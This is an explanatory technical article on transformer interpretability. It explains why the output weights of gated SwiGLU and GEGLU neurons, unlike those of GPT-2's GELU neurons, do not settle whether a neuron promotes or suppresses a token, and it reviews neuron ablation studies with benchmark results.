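# Why a gated neuron's output weights do not tell whether it promotes or suppresses a token

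## How a neuron's output weights raise and lower token scores

A large language model continues a text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. At each position, it scores every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score makes a token more likely to come next. Interpretability researchers try to explain how a model's internal parts produce these scores. The neuron is the smallest part they commonly study. An obvious question about a neuron is which tokens it promotes, by raising their scores, and which it suppresses, by lowering them.

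For GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, a researcher can usually tell whether a neuron promotes or suppresses a token from the neuron's output weights, a fixed list of numbers, without running the model. Most current models use gated neurons, for which these weights can give the wrong answer. This section starts with GPT-2 because one step of the reasoning that works there can fail for gated neurons.

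### The residual stream and the unembedding

GPT-2 and its successors are transformers, which are neural networks built from a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how these layers fit together, and much later work on transformer internals follows its description. At every token position the model holds a vector called the residual stream, which is a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2. The vector starts out as a stored representation of the token at that position. Attention layers then bring in information from other positions, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process what is present at a single position. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it.

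Each layer adds to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so the final vector is the sum of the starting representation and every layer's contribution. An early contribution persists to the end unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

The model turns the final residual stream vector into predictions using an unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary (50,257 in GPT-2). A token's score, also called its logit, is the dot product of the final residual stream vector, after a rescaling step described below, with that token's unembedding vector. A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It is positive when the vectors point in broadly the same direction, negative when they point in opposing directions, and zero when they are at right angles. The softmax function then converts the scores to probabilities by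 exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Because the residual stream is a sum, each token's score is also a sum, to which every layer contributes. An MLP layer's contribution splits further into contributions from its individual neurons.

### What one neuron adds

A neuron is one hidden dimension of an MLP layer. In GPT-2 it has a vector of input weights, a bias and a vector of output weights, all fixed after training. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) describes the neuron's computation, which has three steps. First, the neuron takes the dot product of its input weights with the normalised residual stream and adds the bias to get the pre-activation. Next, a simple curve called the activation function converts the pre-activation into the activation. Finally, the neuron multiplies its output weights by the activation, and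 the layer adds the resulting vector to the residual stream, along with the vectors from its other neurons and a constant.

An MLP neuron's output weights stay the same from one text to the next, and only its activation changes. The weights define a line through the residual stream's vector space, and the neuron can only push the stream along that line. The size of the activation determines how far it pushes, and the sign determines whether it pushes in the direction of the output weights or the opposite direction.

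### The direct effect on a token's score

Write a for the activation, w for the output weights and u for the unembedding vector of some token t. The neuron adds a × w to the residual stream, and the score of t is a dot product with u, so the neuron changes that score by

direct effect on t = a × (w · u).

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) split the effect the same way in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They call w · u the static score because it does not depend on the input, and they call a the dynamic coefficient because it changes with the input but is the same for all tokens.

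Suppose the residual stream had only three entries and a neuron had output weights (1, 0, −2). If the unembedding vector for "cat" is (2, 1, 0), its dot product with the output weights is 2. If the vector for "dog" is (0, 1, 1), the dot product is −2. With an activation of 1.5, the neuron raises the score of "cat" by 3 and lowers that of "dog" by 3. With an activation of −1.5, it lowers "cat" by 3 and raises "dog" by 3, even though its weights are the same. A neuron raises a token's score when the activation and the dot product have the same sign, and lowers it when their signs differ.

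The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which GPT-2 applies just before the unembedding. This step subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies learned weights and biases. As Elhage and colleagues explain, everything except the division is a fixed transformation, which one can fold into the unembedding matrix in advance. The direct effect then becomes a × (w · u) / s, where s is the divisor. Since s is positive and the same for every token at that position, it changes the size of the effects but not their sign or order. The one approximation is to treat s as given, when it actually depends on the whole residual stream, including the neuron's own contribution. A neuron that adds a very long vector therefore also increases s, which shrinks the differences between all the scores.

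Geva and colleagues tested how much ignoring layer normalisation changes the results. For each neuron in GPT-2, they took the 30 tokens with the highest dot products, first using the raw output weights and then using the output weights after layer normalisation. The two lists overlapped by 64.5% on average, while the first list overlapped by roughly 0% with a list from a random vector. An overlap of 64.5% is enough to identify the theme of a list, but hardly enough to rely on any single token in it.

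The formula describes changes in scores, and a higher score does not guarantee a higher probability. Softmax divides by a total over the whole vocabulary, so a neuron that raised every score by the same amount would leave all the probabilities unchanged. A token gains probability only if its score rises by more than a kind of average of the changes in the other tokens' scores, weighted towards tokens that are already likely. In practice, this difference matters most for neurons that shift a large part of the vocabulary, and much less for neurons that affect a few dozen tokens.

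The other limit is that the direct effect covers only what the neuron's own contribution does at the unembedding, not the effects of later layers acting on that contribution. This omits nothing for the last MLP layer, which has no layers after it. In earlier layers, the contribution changes the residual stream that hundreds or thousands of later neurons take as input. Their activation functions are nonlinear, so one cannot find the total effect by multiplying the weights through to the end. Some later neurons may undo the contribution. Elhage and colleagues observed neurons whose output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights, and suggested that these may delete information that earlier layers added.

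### ReLU, GELU and Swish

The sign of w · u is fixed for a given neuron, but the sign of its activation depends on the text. The activation function determines how positive or negative the activation can be.

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is the simplest. It returns the input x if x is positive and zero otherwise, which can be written as max(x, 0). GPT-2 uses GELU, the Gaussian error linear unit. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, defined it as x × Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. They arrived at it by imagining a switch that lets the input through with probability Φ(x) and otherwise returns zero. GELU(x) is the average output of that switch. An input of 2 gets through about 98% of the time, so GELU(2) is about 1.95. An input of −2 gets through about 2.3% of the time, so GELU(−2) is about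 −0.05.

The third function, x × sigmoid(x), is called both SiLU and Swish. Here sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the function as the SiLU for networks that learn to play Tetris and Atari games. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, ran an automated search over candidate functions, picked the family x × sigmoid(βx), and named it Swish. With β equal to 1, the usual setting in language models, Swish is identical to SiLU. A larger β brings the curve closer to ReLU.

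| Function | Formula | Lowest value | At x = −3 | At x = −2 | At x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(x, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| GELU | x × Φ(x) | about −0.17, near x = −0.75 | −0.004 | −0.05 | 1.95 |
| Swish (SiLU) | x × sigmoid(x) | about −0.28, near x = −1.28 | −0.14 | −0.24 | 1.76 |

ReLU, GELU and Swish have no upper limit, but each has a minimum. GELU and Swish reach theirs in a shallow dip. As x falls below zero, the function goes slightly negative, reaches its lowest value, and then rises back towards zero. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) uses a common form for all three functions, the input times a factor between 0 and 1. For ReLU the factor is a step, 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, while for GELU and Swish it rises smoothly. Because the factor is never negative, the activation cannot have the opposite sign to the pre-activation.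 For positive inputs to GELU or Swish, the factor is at least one half and rises with the input, so the output keeps most of a large input. For very negative inputs, the factor shrinks faster than the input grows in magnitude, so the product approaches zero.

Swish's dip is deeper and wider than GELU's. At −3, GELU is almost zero, while Swish is still at about half of its lowest value. Trained networks also use this part of the curve. Ramachandran and colleagues found that a large share of the pre-activations in an image-recognition network with Swish fell between −5 and 0.

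### Why the output weights nearly settle the direction

With ReLU the activation is zero or positive, so a neuron either has no direct effect on a token's score or moves it in the direction given by w · u. With GELU the neuron can also move the score the other way, but only slightly. For example, if w · u is 2, as for "cat" in the example above, and s is 1, a pre-activation of 2 raises the token's score by about 3.9, which multiplies its weight in the softmax by roughly 50. A pre-activation of −2 lowers the score by about 0.09, which multiplies the weight by 0.91. No pre-activation can lower the score by more than 0.34, but there is no limit on how much one can raise it.

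So a strongly active GELU neuron has a positive activation, and the sign of w · u is enough to tell whether it promotes or suppresses the token. Measured activations are consistent with this. Gurnee and colleagues took five copies of GPT-2 that differ only in the random starting point of their training, and looked for neurons that respond to the same inputs in every copy. These neurons, between 1% and 5% of the total, usually have negative pre-activations and occasionally very positive ones. They add almost nothing to the residual stream at most positions and push it strongly in one direction at a few. The pre-activations of the remaining neurons mostly follow an ordinary bell curve, so the asymmetry in their activations comes only from GELU, which flattens the negative part of the curve.

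In such models, the output weights also show which tokens a neuron suppresses, namely those for which w · u is negative. Geva and colleagues measured the contributions of the ten most influential neurons in each layer when the model's eventual prediction moved into first place. In WikiLM, a 16-layer model with ReLU, the highest of the ten contributions to that token's score averaged 1.2 and the lowest averaged −0.8. ReLU activations are never negative, so every negative contribution in WikiLM must have come from a neuron whose output weights point away from the token.

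GELU activations can be slightly negative, which reverses the effect of a neuron's output weights on token scores. Geva and colleagues ranked neurons by the length of the vector that each one adds, which is the absolute activation times the length of the output weight vector. In GPT-2, neurons with negative activations sometimes appeared among the ten most influential in a layer. This can happen when the output weight vector is long enough. An activation of −0.17 on a vector twelve times the usual length moves the residual stream about as far as an activation of 2 on a vector of the usual length. Geva and colleagues suggested that GELU owes part of its success to this ability to reverse the scores. They did not report how often it happens, so the evidence supports treating such neurons as exceptions but does not show how rare they are.

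The ten longest vectors that a layer's neurons contribute typically make up around 5% of the summed length of all such vectors, and more than 10% in some layers. Those ten neurons are only 0.24% of the layer, so each has far more influence than average. But most of the total still comes from thousands of weaker contributions, and when a GELU neuron's activation is small, its output weights alone do not show whether it raises or lowers a token's score.

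### Reading a neuron through the vocabulary

If a neuron's output weights nearly determine whether it raises or lowers a token's score, one can compute w · u for every token in the vocabulary, sort the results, and read the top tokens as the ones the neuron promotes. This method, called vocabulary projection, grew out of the "logit lens" by the blogger nostalgebraist, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at intermediate layers to show how a prediction develops. Geva and colleagues applied the idea to single neurons and tested whether the resulting lists were meaningful. They sampled ten neurons per layer from WikiLM and from GPT-2 and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns shared by at least four of the top 30 tokens. In WikiLM, 55.1% of the tokens belonged to such a pattern, compared with 22.7% for random vectors; in GPT-2, the figures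 were 37% and 16%. One GPT-2 neuron had a list of drinks and foods ("coffee", "tea", "soda", "sushi"), and another had a list of relative pronouns.

Intervening on a neuron is a better test of whether it promotes the tokens on its list than checking that the list is coherent. Geva and colleagues picked ten GPT-2 neurons with lists of words such as "safe", "thank" and "respectful", and fixed their activations at 3 while the model continued prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Choosing a positive value assumes, as the whole method does, that an active neuron raises the scores of the tokens at the top of its list. By the direct-effect formula, an activation of −3 would have lowered the scores of those same words, but GELU cannot produce that value.

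Gurnee and colleagues used the method to define "prediction neurons" and "suppression neurons" in GPT-2, and by 2025 it was considered well established (Gerstner and Schütze, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*). The activations of GPT-2's neurons have a lower bound, but those of gated neurons in newer models can be arbitrarily large in either direction, as Gerstner and Schütze (2026) point out in *GLUScope*.

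## How a gate lets one neuron push in both directions

A GPT-2 neuron takes one dot product with the residual stream, and GELU then maps negative values close to zero. A gated neuron takes two dot products with separate input weights, applies an activation function to one of them, and multiplies the results. The other dot product keeps its sign, so the product can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive.

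### From the gated linear unit to SwiGLU

Dauphin and colleagues introduced the gated linear unit (GLU) in 2016 for language models built from convolutional layers. In a GLU, the sigmoid function turns one of the two dot products into a number between 0 and 1, which then multiplies the other dot product. This number is called a gate because it blocks almost all of the other value when it is near 0 and lets almost all of it through when it is near 1.

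Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, put this structure into the MLP layers of a transformer and tried other functions in place of the sigmoid. The version with Swish has the name SwiGLU. For a single neuron, with x as the normalised residual stream vector, the computation is:

gate value g = gate weights · x

linear input value v = linear input weights · x

activation a = Swish(g) × v

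A gated neuron differs from a GPT-2 neuron only in how the model computes a. It still adds a × w to the residual stream, and its direct effect on a token's score is still a × (w · u) / s.

The names vary between sources. Model code usually uses "up" for the linear input weights and "down" for the output weights. ONNX, a standard format for exchanging models, uses "linear (value) input" for v in its definition of *SwiGLU*.

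A third set of weights adds parameters and computation to each neuron. Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the comparison with ordinary MLP layers fair. The gated layers still predicted held-out text better. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) described the theoretical reasons as poorly understood.

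### Which current models have gated neurons

SwiGLU is still the most widely adopted kind of gated layer, according to *Prox* (2026), a paper on making MLP layers more efficient, which gives Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. DeepSeek trained both of its V4 models with SwiGLU (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026), and OpenAI's two open-weight models use a modified form of it (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). Google's Gemma models use GEGLU, which has GELU in place of Swish. All of these models have published weights, so outside researchers can inspect their neurons.

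Some recent models don't follow this pattern. The model card for Moonshot's *Kimi K3* lists a different gated function, SiTU-GLU. The neurons in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) have no gate, and their activations cannot be negative.

DeepSeek-V4, gpt-oss and Nemotron 3 Nano are mixture-of-experts models. Each of their MLP layers consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token (4 of 128 in gpt-oss-120b). The model then multiplies each chosen expert's output by a weight from the router, which adds one more factor between a neuron's activation and the residual stream. In gpt-oss this weight comes from a softmax, so it is always positive and can shrink a neuron's contribution but not change its sign.

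### The four sign combinations

The gate value and the linear input value can each be positive or negative, which gives four combinations. The last column of the table shows the activation for each combination, using gate values of 3 and −3 and linear input values of 2 and −2.

| Gate value | Linear input value | Activation | Possible size | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | positive | no limit | +5.7 |
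| positive | negative | negative | no limit | −5.7 |
| negative | positive | negative | at most about 0.28 times the linear input value | −0.28 |
| negative | negative | positive | at most about 0.28 times the linear input value | +0.28 |

When the gate value g is positive, Swish(g) is also positive, so the activation has the same sign as the linear input value. For large positive g, Swish(g) is almost equal to g, so the activation is close to the product of the two dot products and can grow without limit in either direction. When g is negative, Swish(g) is slightly negative, so the activation has the opposite sign to the linear input value. The activation is then usually small, because Swish(g) never falls below about −0.28.

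Much of the total activation seems to come from open gates, meaning clearly positive gate values. Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, trained SwiGLU language models with 9 million and 30 million parameters and recorded their gate values. Only 2.7% of the gate values in the smaller model and 5.0% in the larger one were above 0.88, but these cases accounted for 49% and 55% of the summed squares of the activations. In these cases, the sign of the linear input value determined the sign of the activation. Models this small are weak evidence about models thousands of times larger, although the share did rise with size.

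*Depth Registers Unlock W4A4 on SwiGLU* (2026) also found rare, extreme activations in a larger model, one with 300 million parameters. The paper is about storing and running models with very low numerical precision, which is difficult when a few values are much larger than the rest. Kurtosis, which measures how much rare extremes dominate a set of numbers, was about 1,900 for the model's SwiGLU activations and about 36 for the input to its attention layers. For a bell curve it is 3. Kurtosis treats positive and negative values alike, so these figures don't show how the extremes split between the two sides.

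Developers of large models have started to limit extreme activations, which can make training unstable. DeepSeek restricted the linear part of SwiGLU to values between −10 and 10 and capped the gate part at 10, and reported that this removed outliers without hurting performance. The activation can still reach about 100 in either direction, so these limits don't favour positive activations over negative ones. According to a summary by arxiviq in *Kimi K3*, Moonshot's SiTU-GLU also restrains large values while keeping SwiGLU's roughly linear response to positive gate values.

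### One neuron in two contexts

Suppose a gated neuron uses the same three-entry residual stream as the GPT-2 example and has the same output weights, (1, 0, −2). The dot product of these weights with the unembedding vector is 2 for "cat" and −2 for "dog". Suppose also that the neuron's gate weights are (1.5, 1.5, 0) and its linear input weights are (0, 0, 2).

In the first context, the normalised residual stream is (1, 1, 1). The gate value is 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 and the linear input value is 2. Swish(3) is about 2.86, so the activation is about 5.7. With s set to 1, the neuron raises the score of "cat" by 11.4 and lowers the score of "dog" by the same amount.

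In the second context, the normalised residual stream is (1, 1, −1). The gate weights have a zero in the third position, so the gate value is still 3. The linear input value is now −2, so the activation is about −5.7. The neuron lowers "cat" by 11.4 and raises "dog" by 11.4.

Compare this with a GELU neuron that has the same output weights:

| Neuron and input | Activation | Change in "cat" | Change in "dog" |
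|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU, gate value 3, linear input value 2 | +5.7 | +11.4 | −11.4 |
| SwiGLU, gate value 3, linear input value −2 | −5.7 | −11.4 | +11.4 |
| GELU, pre-activation 3 | +3.0 | +6.0 | −6.0 |
| GELU, pre-activation −3 | −0.004 | −0.008 | +0.008 |

Reversing the input of the GELU neuron almost switches it off. The neuron can lower the logit of "cat" by at most 0.34. To lower it by 11.4, it would need output weights more than thirty times as large, and it would then raise "cat" far more whenever its pre-activation was positive. The SwiGLU neuron is equally strong in both directions. It multiplies the softmax weight of "cat" by about 90,000 in the first context and divides it by the same amount in the second.

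A researcher who looked only at the output weights would list "cat" among the tokens that this neuron promotes. That is right in the first context but wrong in the second, although the neuron is equally active in both. Checking the gate value would not help, because it is 3 both times. The researcher would also need the third entry of the residual stream, which only the linear input weights read.

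### It takes two different sets of input weights

Multiplying the gate's output by the linear input value is not enough to make negative activations possible. If the gate weights and the linear input weights were identical, the linear input value would always equal the gate value g, and the activation would be Swish(g) × g, which is g² × sigmoid(g). Neither factor is ever negative, so this neuron could only push in the direction of its output weights.

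Some current models use squared ReLU, an ungated function that returns zero for negative inputs and the square of the input for positive ones. A gated neuron with ReLU on the gate computes the same function if its gate weights and its other input weights are identical, since max(g, 0) × g = max(g, 0)². The experts in Nemotron 3 Nano use squared ReLU. Because its output is never negative, the sign of w · u determines whether one of their neurons raises or lowers a token's score. The sign is a less strict guide in GPT-2, whose activation function dips below zero.

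Output weights therefore still indicate direction in some new models, depending on the activation function, which a researcher has to check for each model. There is some reason to prefer SwiGLU, though. *Training nGPT* (2026) compares SwiGLU with squared ReLU in a transformer variant that keeps its vectors at a fixed length. SwiGLU reached a lower training loss, and the gap grew with scale to about 1%. It ran up to 5% slower, but the paper recommends it as the default for that design.

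Gerstner and Schütze examined 12 models and found that many neurons in trained SwiGLU models have gate weights and linear input weights that are nearly perpendicular. In such a neuron, residual stream vectors that make the gate value large can make the linear input value either positive or negative, as in the "cat" and "dog" example.

### Where the sign comes from in other gated variants

Shazeer tested five gated layers, which differ only in what happens to the gate value before the multiplication. The test model was a 12-layer transformer trained to fill in missing stretches of text. The last column of the table gives the model's log-perplexity on held-out text after the full training run, where lower is better.

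| Variant | Factor from the gate | Range of that factor | Sign of the activation | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLU | sigmoid(g) | between 0 and 1 | always that of the linear input value | 1.663 |
| ReGLU | max(g, 0) | 0 and above | that of the linear input value, or zero activation when g is negative | 1.645 |
| GEGLU | GELU(g) | about −0.17 and above | that of the linear input value when g is positive, the opposite when g is negative | 1.633 |
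| SwiGLU | Swish(g) | about −0.28 and above | as for GEGLU | 1.636 |
| Bilinear | g | any number | positive if g and the linear input value have the same sign, otherwise negative | 1.648 |

The sign of a neuron's activation is easiest to predict in the original GLU. Its gate factor is always positive, even when the gate is nearly closed, so the activation has the same sign as the linear input value. ReGLU is almost as simple, since a negative gate value switches the neuron off. In both variants, the gate affects how strongly the neuron pushes but not in which direction.

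When the gate value is positive, GEGLU and SwiGLU determine the sign as ReGLU does, but a negative gate value does not switch them off completely. GELU dips less far below zero than Swish does, so a Gemma neuron with a negative gate value cannot push as far as a SwiGLU neuron with the same linear input value can.

The bilinear layer has no activation function, and its two dot products are interchangeable, so neither is strictly a gate. Making one of them negative reverses the activation's sign without shrinking it, so all four sign combinations can produce equally large activations. MemGLU, a gate built by Ge and colleagues, is similar in this respect. It replaces Swish with a curve that rises to a peak and falls back to zero for positive inputs, and does the same with the opposite sign for negative inputs. In their small models, its final loss stayed within about 0.1% of SwiGLU's, slightly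 better at 9 million parameters and slightly worse at 30 million.

Shazeer's results don't show whether models predict better because their neurons can push both ways. All five gated layers beat the ungated ones, which scored 1.677 with ReLU, 1.679 with GELU and 1.683 with Swish. But the gated layers also differ in other ways, such as multiplying two functions of the input and having fewer neurons with more weights each. None of the comparisons separates the effect of the sign from these other changes. A gated layer restricted to positive linear input values would be a more direct test. The ranking among the best variants means little, because GEGLU and SwiGLU differ by 0.003 and Shazeer ran each full-length training only once. In shorter training runs, repeats of the same layer varied by between 0.003 and 0.010.

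### The added 1 in gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss models are a partial exception among SwiGLU models. In a footnote to the model card, OpenAI calls its implementation "unconventional" and mentions clamping and a residual connection, without giving a formula. The formula appears in Oakland University's *GPT-OSS*, a teaching handout that goes through the model's code:

activation = g × sigmoid(1.702 × g) × (v + 1)

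The code first limits the linear input value to between −7 and 7 and caps the gate value at 7. The constant 1.702 makes the Swish curve steeper, so it closely follows GELU. The added 1 is the important change for the sign.

If G is the gate factor, g × sigmoid(1.702 × g), then multiplying out the brackets gives an activation of G × v + G. The first term is the activation of an ordinary gated neuron. The second is almost exactly the activation that a GPT-2 neuron would have if its input weights were the gate weights. It can be strongly positive but never strongly negative, and it is presumably the "residual connection" in OpenAI's footnote.

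As a result, positive and negative activations are no longer symmetric when the gate is open. The activation turns negative only when the linear input value falls below −1, rather than below 0. With the gate value at 3, linear input values of 2 and −2 give activations of about +8.9 and −3.0, where standard SwiGLU gives +5.7 and −5.7. The activation's limits are also uneven, at about +56 and −42.

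The effect of the shift depends on how widely the linear input values spread. If they follow a bell curve centred on zero, an open gate gives a negative activation half of the time without the shift. With the shift, that share falls to 31% for a standard deviation of 2, 16% for a standard deviation of 1, and about 2% for a standard deviation of 0.5. So with the shift, a neuron whose linear input values stay close to zero behaves much like a GPT-2 neuron, and its output weights are a fairly good guide to its direction.

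But the constant in the code does not show where the trained model's linear input values are centred. According to the handout, gpt-oss also has learned biases, including one for each neuron's linear input value. A bias of −1 would cancel the added 1, except for its interaction with the clamping. The added 1 is therefore better understood as a starting point that favours positive activations, and only measurements on the trained model could show how much of that preference remains.

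An experiment by a small company hints at what training does with such an offset. In *What's actually different about GPT-OSS?*, Costello and Hsu (2025) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and let each layer learn its own offset instead of fixing it at 1. Training kept the offset positive, but in most layers it was around 0.55, only about half of OpenAI's. It was near 0.1 in the first layer and slightly above 1 in the last. On the bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an offset of 0.55 would leave 29% of open-gate activations negative, which is far too many to treat as exceptions. Costello and Hsu also found that OpenAI's fixed constants did slightly worse than standard SwiGLU, which may be one reason to doubt that the added 1 will spread to other models.

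### What the output weights still determine

As in GPT-2, a gated neuron's output weights still fix the line along which it can push the residual stream. Only the direction along that line depends on the context.

A neuron's direct effects on the token scores therefore always keep the same proportions. In the example, the scores of "cat" and "dog" change by equal amounts in opposite directions in every context. A token whose unembedding vector is (1, 0, 0) has a dot product of 1 with the output weights, so its score always changes in the same direction as that of "cat", by half as much. The neuron has no direct effect on a token whose dot product is zero. When the activation changes sign, all the direct effects change sign.

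Vocabulary projection therefore still shows which tokens a gated neuron affects most strongly. Sorting the tokens by w · u puts these tokens at the two ends of the list, and the neuron always moves the two ends in opposite directions. If one end holds names of drinks and the other holds relative pronouns, the neuron raises the scores of one group and lowers those of the other, but the list doesn't show which group gains at a given position. Even the choice of which end to call the top is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both the linear input weights and the output weights leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged.

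The same problem affects experiments that set a neuron's activation by hand, as Geva and colleagues did to promote polite words in GPT-2. For a SwiGLU neuron with the same list of words, −3 is as realistic an activation as +3. Setting it to +3 shows how the neuron can affect those words, but a researcher has to run the model on ordinary text and record the activation's sign to learn whether the neuron promotes or suppresses them there.

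## What a slightly negative gate does to the sign

A gated neuron's activation has the same sign as its linear input value when the gate value is positive, and the opposite sign when the gate value is slightly negative. For example, Swish(−1) is about −0.27, so a gate value of −1 and a linear input value of 2 give an activation of about −0.54. If the linear input value is −2 instead, the activation is about +0.54.

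The neuron from the "cat" and "dog" example has a dot product of 2 with "cat", so an activation of −0.54 lowers the score of "cat" by about 1.1 and divides its softmax weight by roughly 3. With the same linear input value but a gate value of +1, the neuron would have raised the score by about 2.9.

### How the reversal fades

The table follows the activation as the gate value falls. The last column replaces Swish with GELU, as in Google's Gemma models.

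| Gate value | SwiGLU, linear input value 2 | SwiGLU, linear input value −2 | GEGLU, linear input value 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.46 | −1.46 | +1.68 |
| −0.1 | −0.095 | +0.095 | −0.092 |
| −1 | −0.54 | +0.54 | −0.32 |
| −1.28 | −0.56 | +0.56 | −0.26 |
| −3 | −0.28 | +0.28 | −0.008 |
| −5 | −0.067 | +0.067 | −0.000003 |
| −10 | −0.0009 | +0.0009 | practically 0 |

The reversal is strongest at a gate value of about −1.28 with Swish and about −0.75 with GELU. At lower gate values it weakens, much faster with GELU than with Swish. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* proves that both functions are negative for every negative input and approach zero as the input goes to −∞. So a very negative gate value still reverses the sign, but the activation is usually too small to matter.

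With Swish, a gate value of −g produces an activation with the opposite sign to that of +g and e^−g times as large, because sigmoid(−g) equals e^−g × sigmoid(g). That factor is 0.90 when g is 0.1, 0.37 when g is 1, 0.05 when g is 3 and 0.007 when g is 5. Close to zero, positive and negative gate values of the same size produce almost equally strong activations, so the neuron behaves much like one in a bilinear layer, where the gate has no activation function.

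The linear input value scales the result, so a negative gate value can still produce a large activation. With a gate value of −1, a linear input value of 21 gives an activation of about −5.7, as strong as the open-gate activations in the earlier example. DeepSeek-V4 prevents this by limiting the linear input value to 10, which keeps reversed activations below about 2.8 in magnitude. The reversal is usually weak in any one neuron, and it matters mainly if it occurs in many neurons at once or if training has made particular neurons depend on it.

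### The assumption that GELU is in practice a ReLU

For years, researchers who studied neurons mostly ignored the dip below zero. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) searched seven Pythia models, which use GELU and have no gates, for neurons that respond to recognisable features such as French text or Go code. In an appendix, the paper acknowledges that many of its intuitions treat GELU as "essentially the same activation as a ReLU". One is that a neuron can act as a logical AND. If two features each add 1 to the pre-activation and the bias is −1, a ReLU neuron is active only when both are present. A GELU neuron would also produce a small negative output when both are absent.

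The assumption was reasonable for such models because ignoring the dip in an ungated GELU neuron changes its activation by at most 0.17. In a SwiGLU neuron, the error can be up to 0.28 times the linear input value, and that value has no fixed limit.

Researchers offered two explanations for why smooth functions outperform ReLU, and only one gave the dip a role in the finished model's computation. The common view, according to Gerstner and Schütze, is that smooth functions are easier to train. Similarly, Elfwing and colleagues described the lowest point of Swish as a "soft floor" that discourages very large weights during training. Hendrycks and Gimpel instead suggested that GELU might help a network approximate complicated functions because it is curved and falls before it rises.

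In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues left both possibilities open. They speculated that the "bowl" of GELU, which is close to a quadratic curve near zero, might let a model express more complex functions, and they asked for case studies. Gerstner and Schütze responded by describing a SwiGLU neuron that raises the score of "again" through a slightly negative gate value. This neuron shows that such a mechanism can exist, but finding out whether models depend on it would take experiments on many neurons.

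### Selecting Wasserstein neurons

*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) reports such experiments on three SwiGLU models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen3 8B Base) and on ungated Pythia models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters. In the SwiGLU models, "pre-activation" means the gate value.

They concentrated on a small group that they call Wasserstein neurons. To find these neurons, they ran each model on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and recorded every neuron's pre-activations. They rescaled each neuron's values to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then computed the Wasserstein distance between their distribution and a standard bell curve. This distance measures how far the values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the main experiments, the Wasserstein neurons are the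 1% of each layer with the largest distances.

An unusual distribution is mainly a convenient sign of what Kong and colleagues call mapping difficulty. A neuron has high mapping difficulty if it gives very different pre-activations to residual stream vectors that are close together. In Llama, the neurons in both the top 1% by distance and the top 1% by mapping difficulty make up between 67% and 83% of those in either group, depending on the layer. Selecting neurons by mapping difficulty instead of distance gave similar results.

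In the Pythia and SwiGLU models, much of what makes these distributions unusual is below zero. Kong and colleagues found less of this in the OPT models, which use ReLU, where negative pre-activations have no effect on the output.

### Zeroing only the negative side

The main experiment replaces each selected neuron's pre-activation with max(pre-activation, 0) and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In a SwiGLU model, a gate value of −1 becomes 0, so an activation of −0.54 or +0.54 also becomes 0. Positive gate values pass through Swish as before. For negative gate values, these neurons therefore behave as if the assumption about ReLU were true.

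This small change did a lot of damage. Kong and colleagues first measured the damage with perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 6.5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 6.5 equally likely tokens. Treating the top 2% of neurons in this way doubled perplexity in Llama and Mistral, and treating 5% doubled it in Qwen. Treating randomly chosen neurons the same way had a much smaller effect.

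A model that predicts text worse may do worse at everything, so Kong and colleagues added a control matched on perplexity. They zeroed the negative gate values of the neurons with the smallest Wasserstein distances, including more neurons until perplexity was as high as after the 1% intervention. This took about 50% of the neurons in Mistral, 35% to 40% in Llama and 20% in Qwen.

They then tested grammar with two sets of sentence pairs. Each pair has a grammatical sentence and a slightly different ungrammatical one. A model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. BLiMP has 67,000 pairs covering a wide range of phenomena. TSE has about 350,000 pairs covering three: agreement between subject and verb, reflexive pronouns such as "herself", and words such as "ever" that need a negative or similar context. Eight further benchmarks test science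 knowledge, common sense, reading comprehension and truthfulness. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with a plain average for these eight.

| Model | Test | Unchanged | Wasserstein 1% | Matched control | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| Llama | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Llama | eight others | 73.8 | 69.9 | 63.3 | 73.9 |
| Mistral | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
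| Mistral | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| Mistral | eight others | 73.2 | 72.3 | 65.1 | 73.2 |
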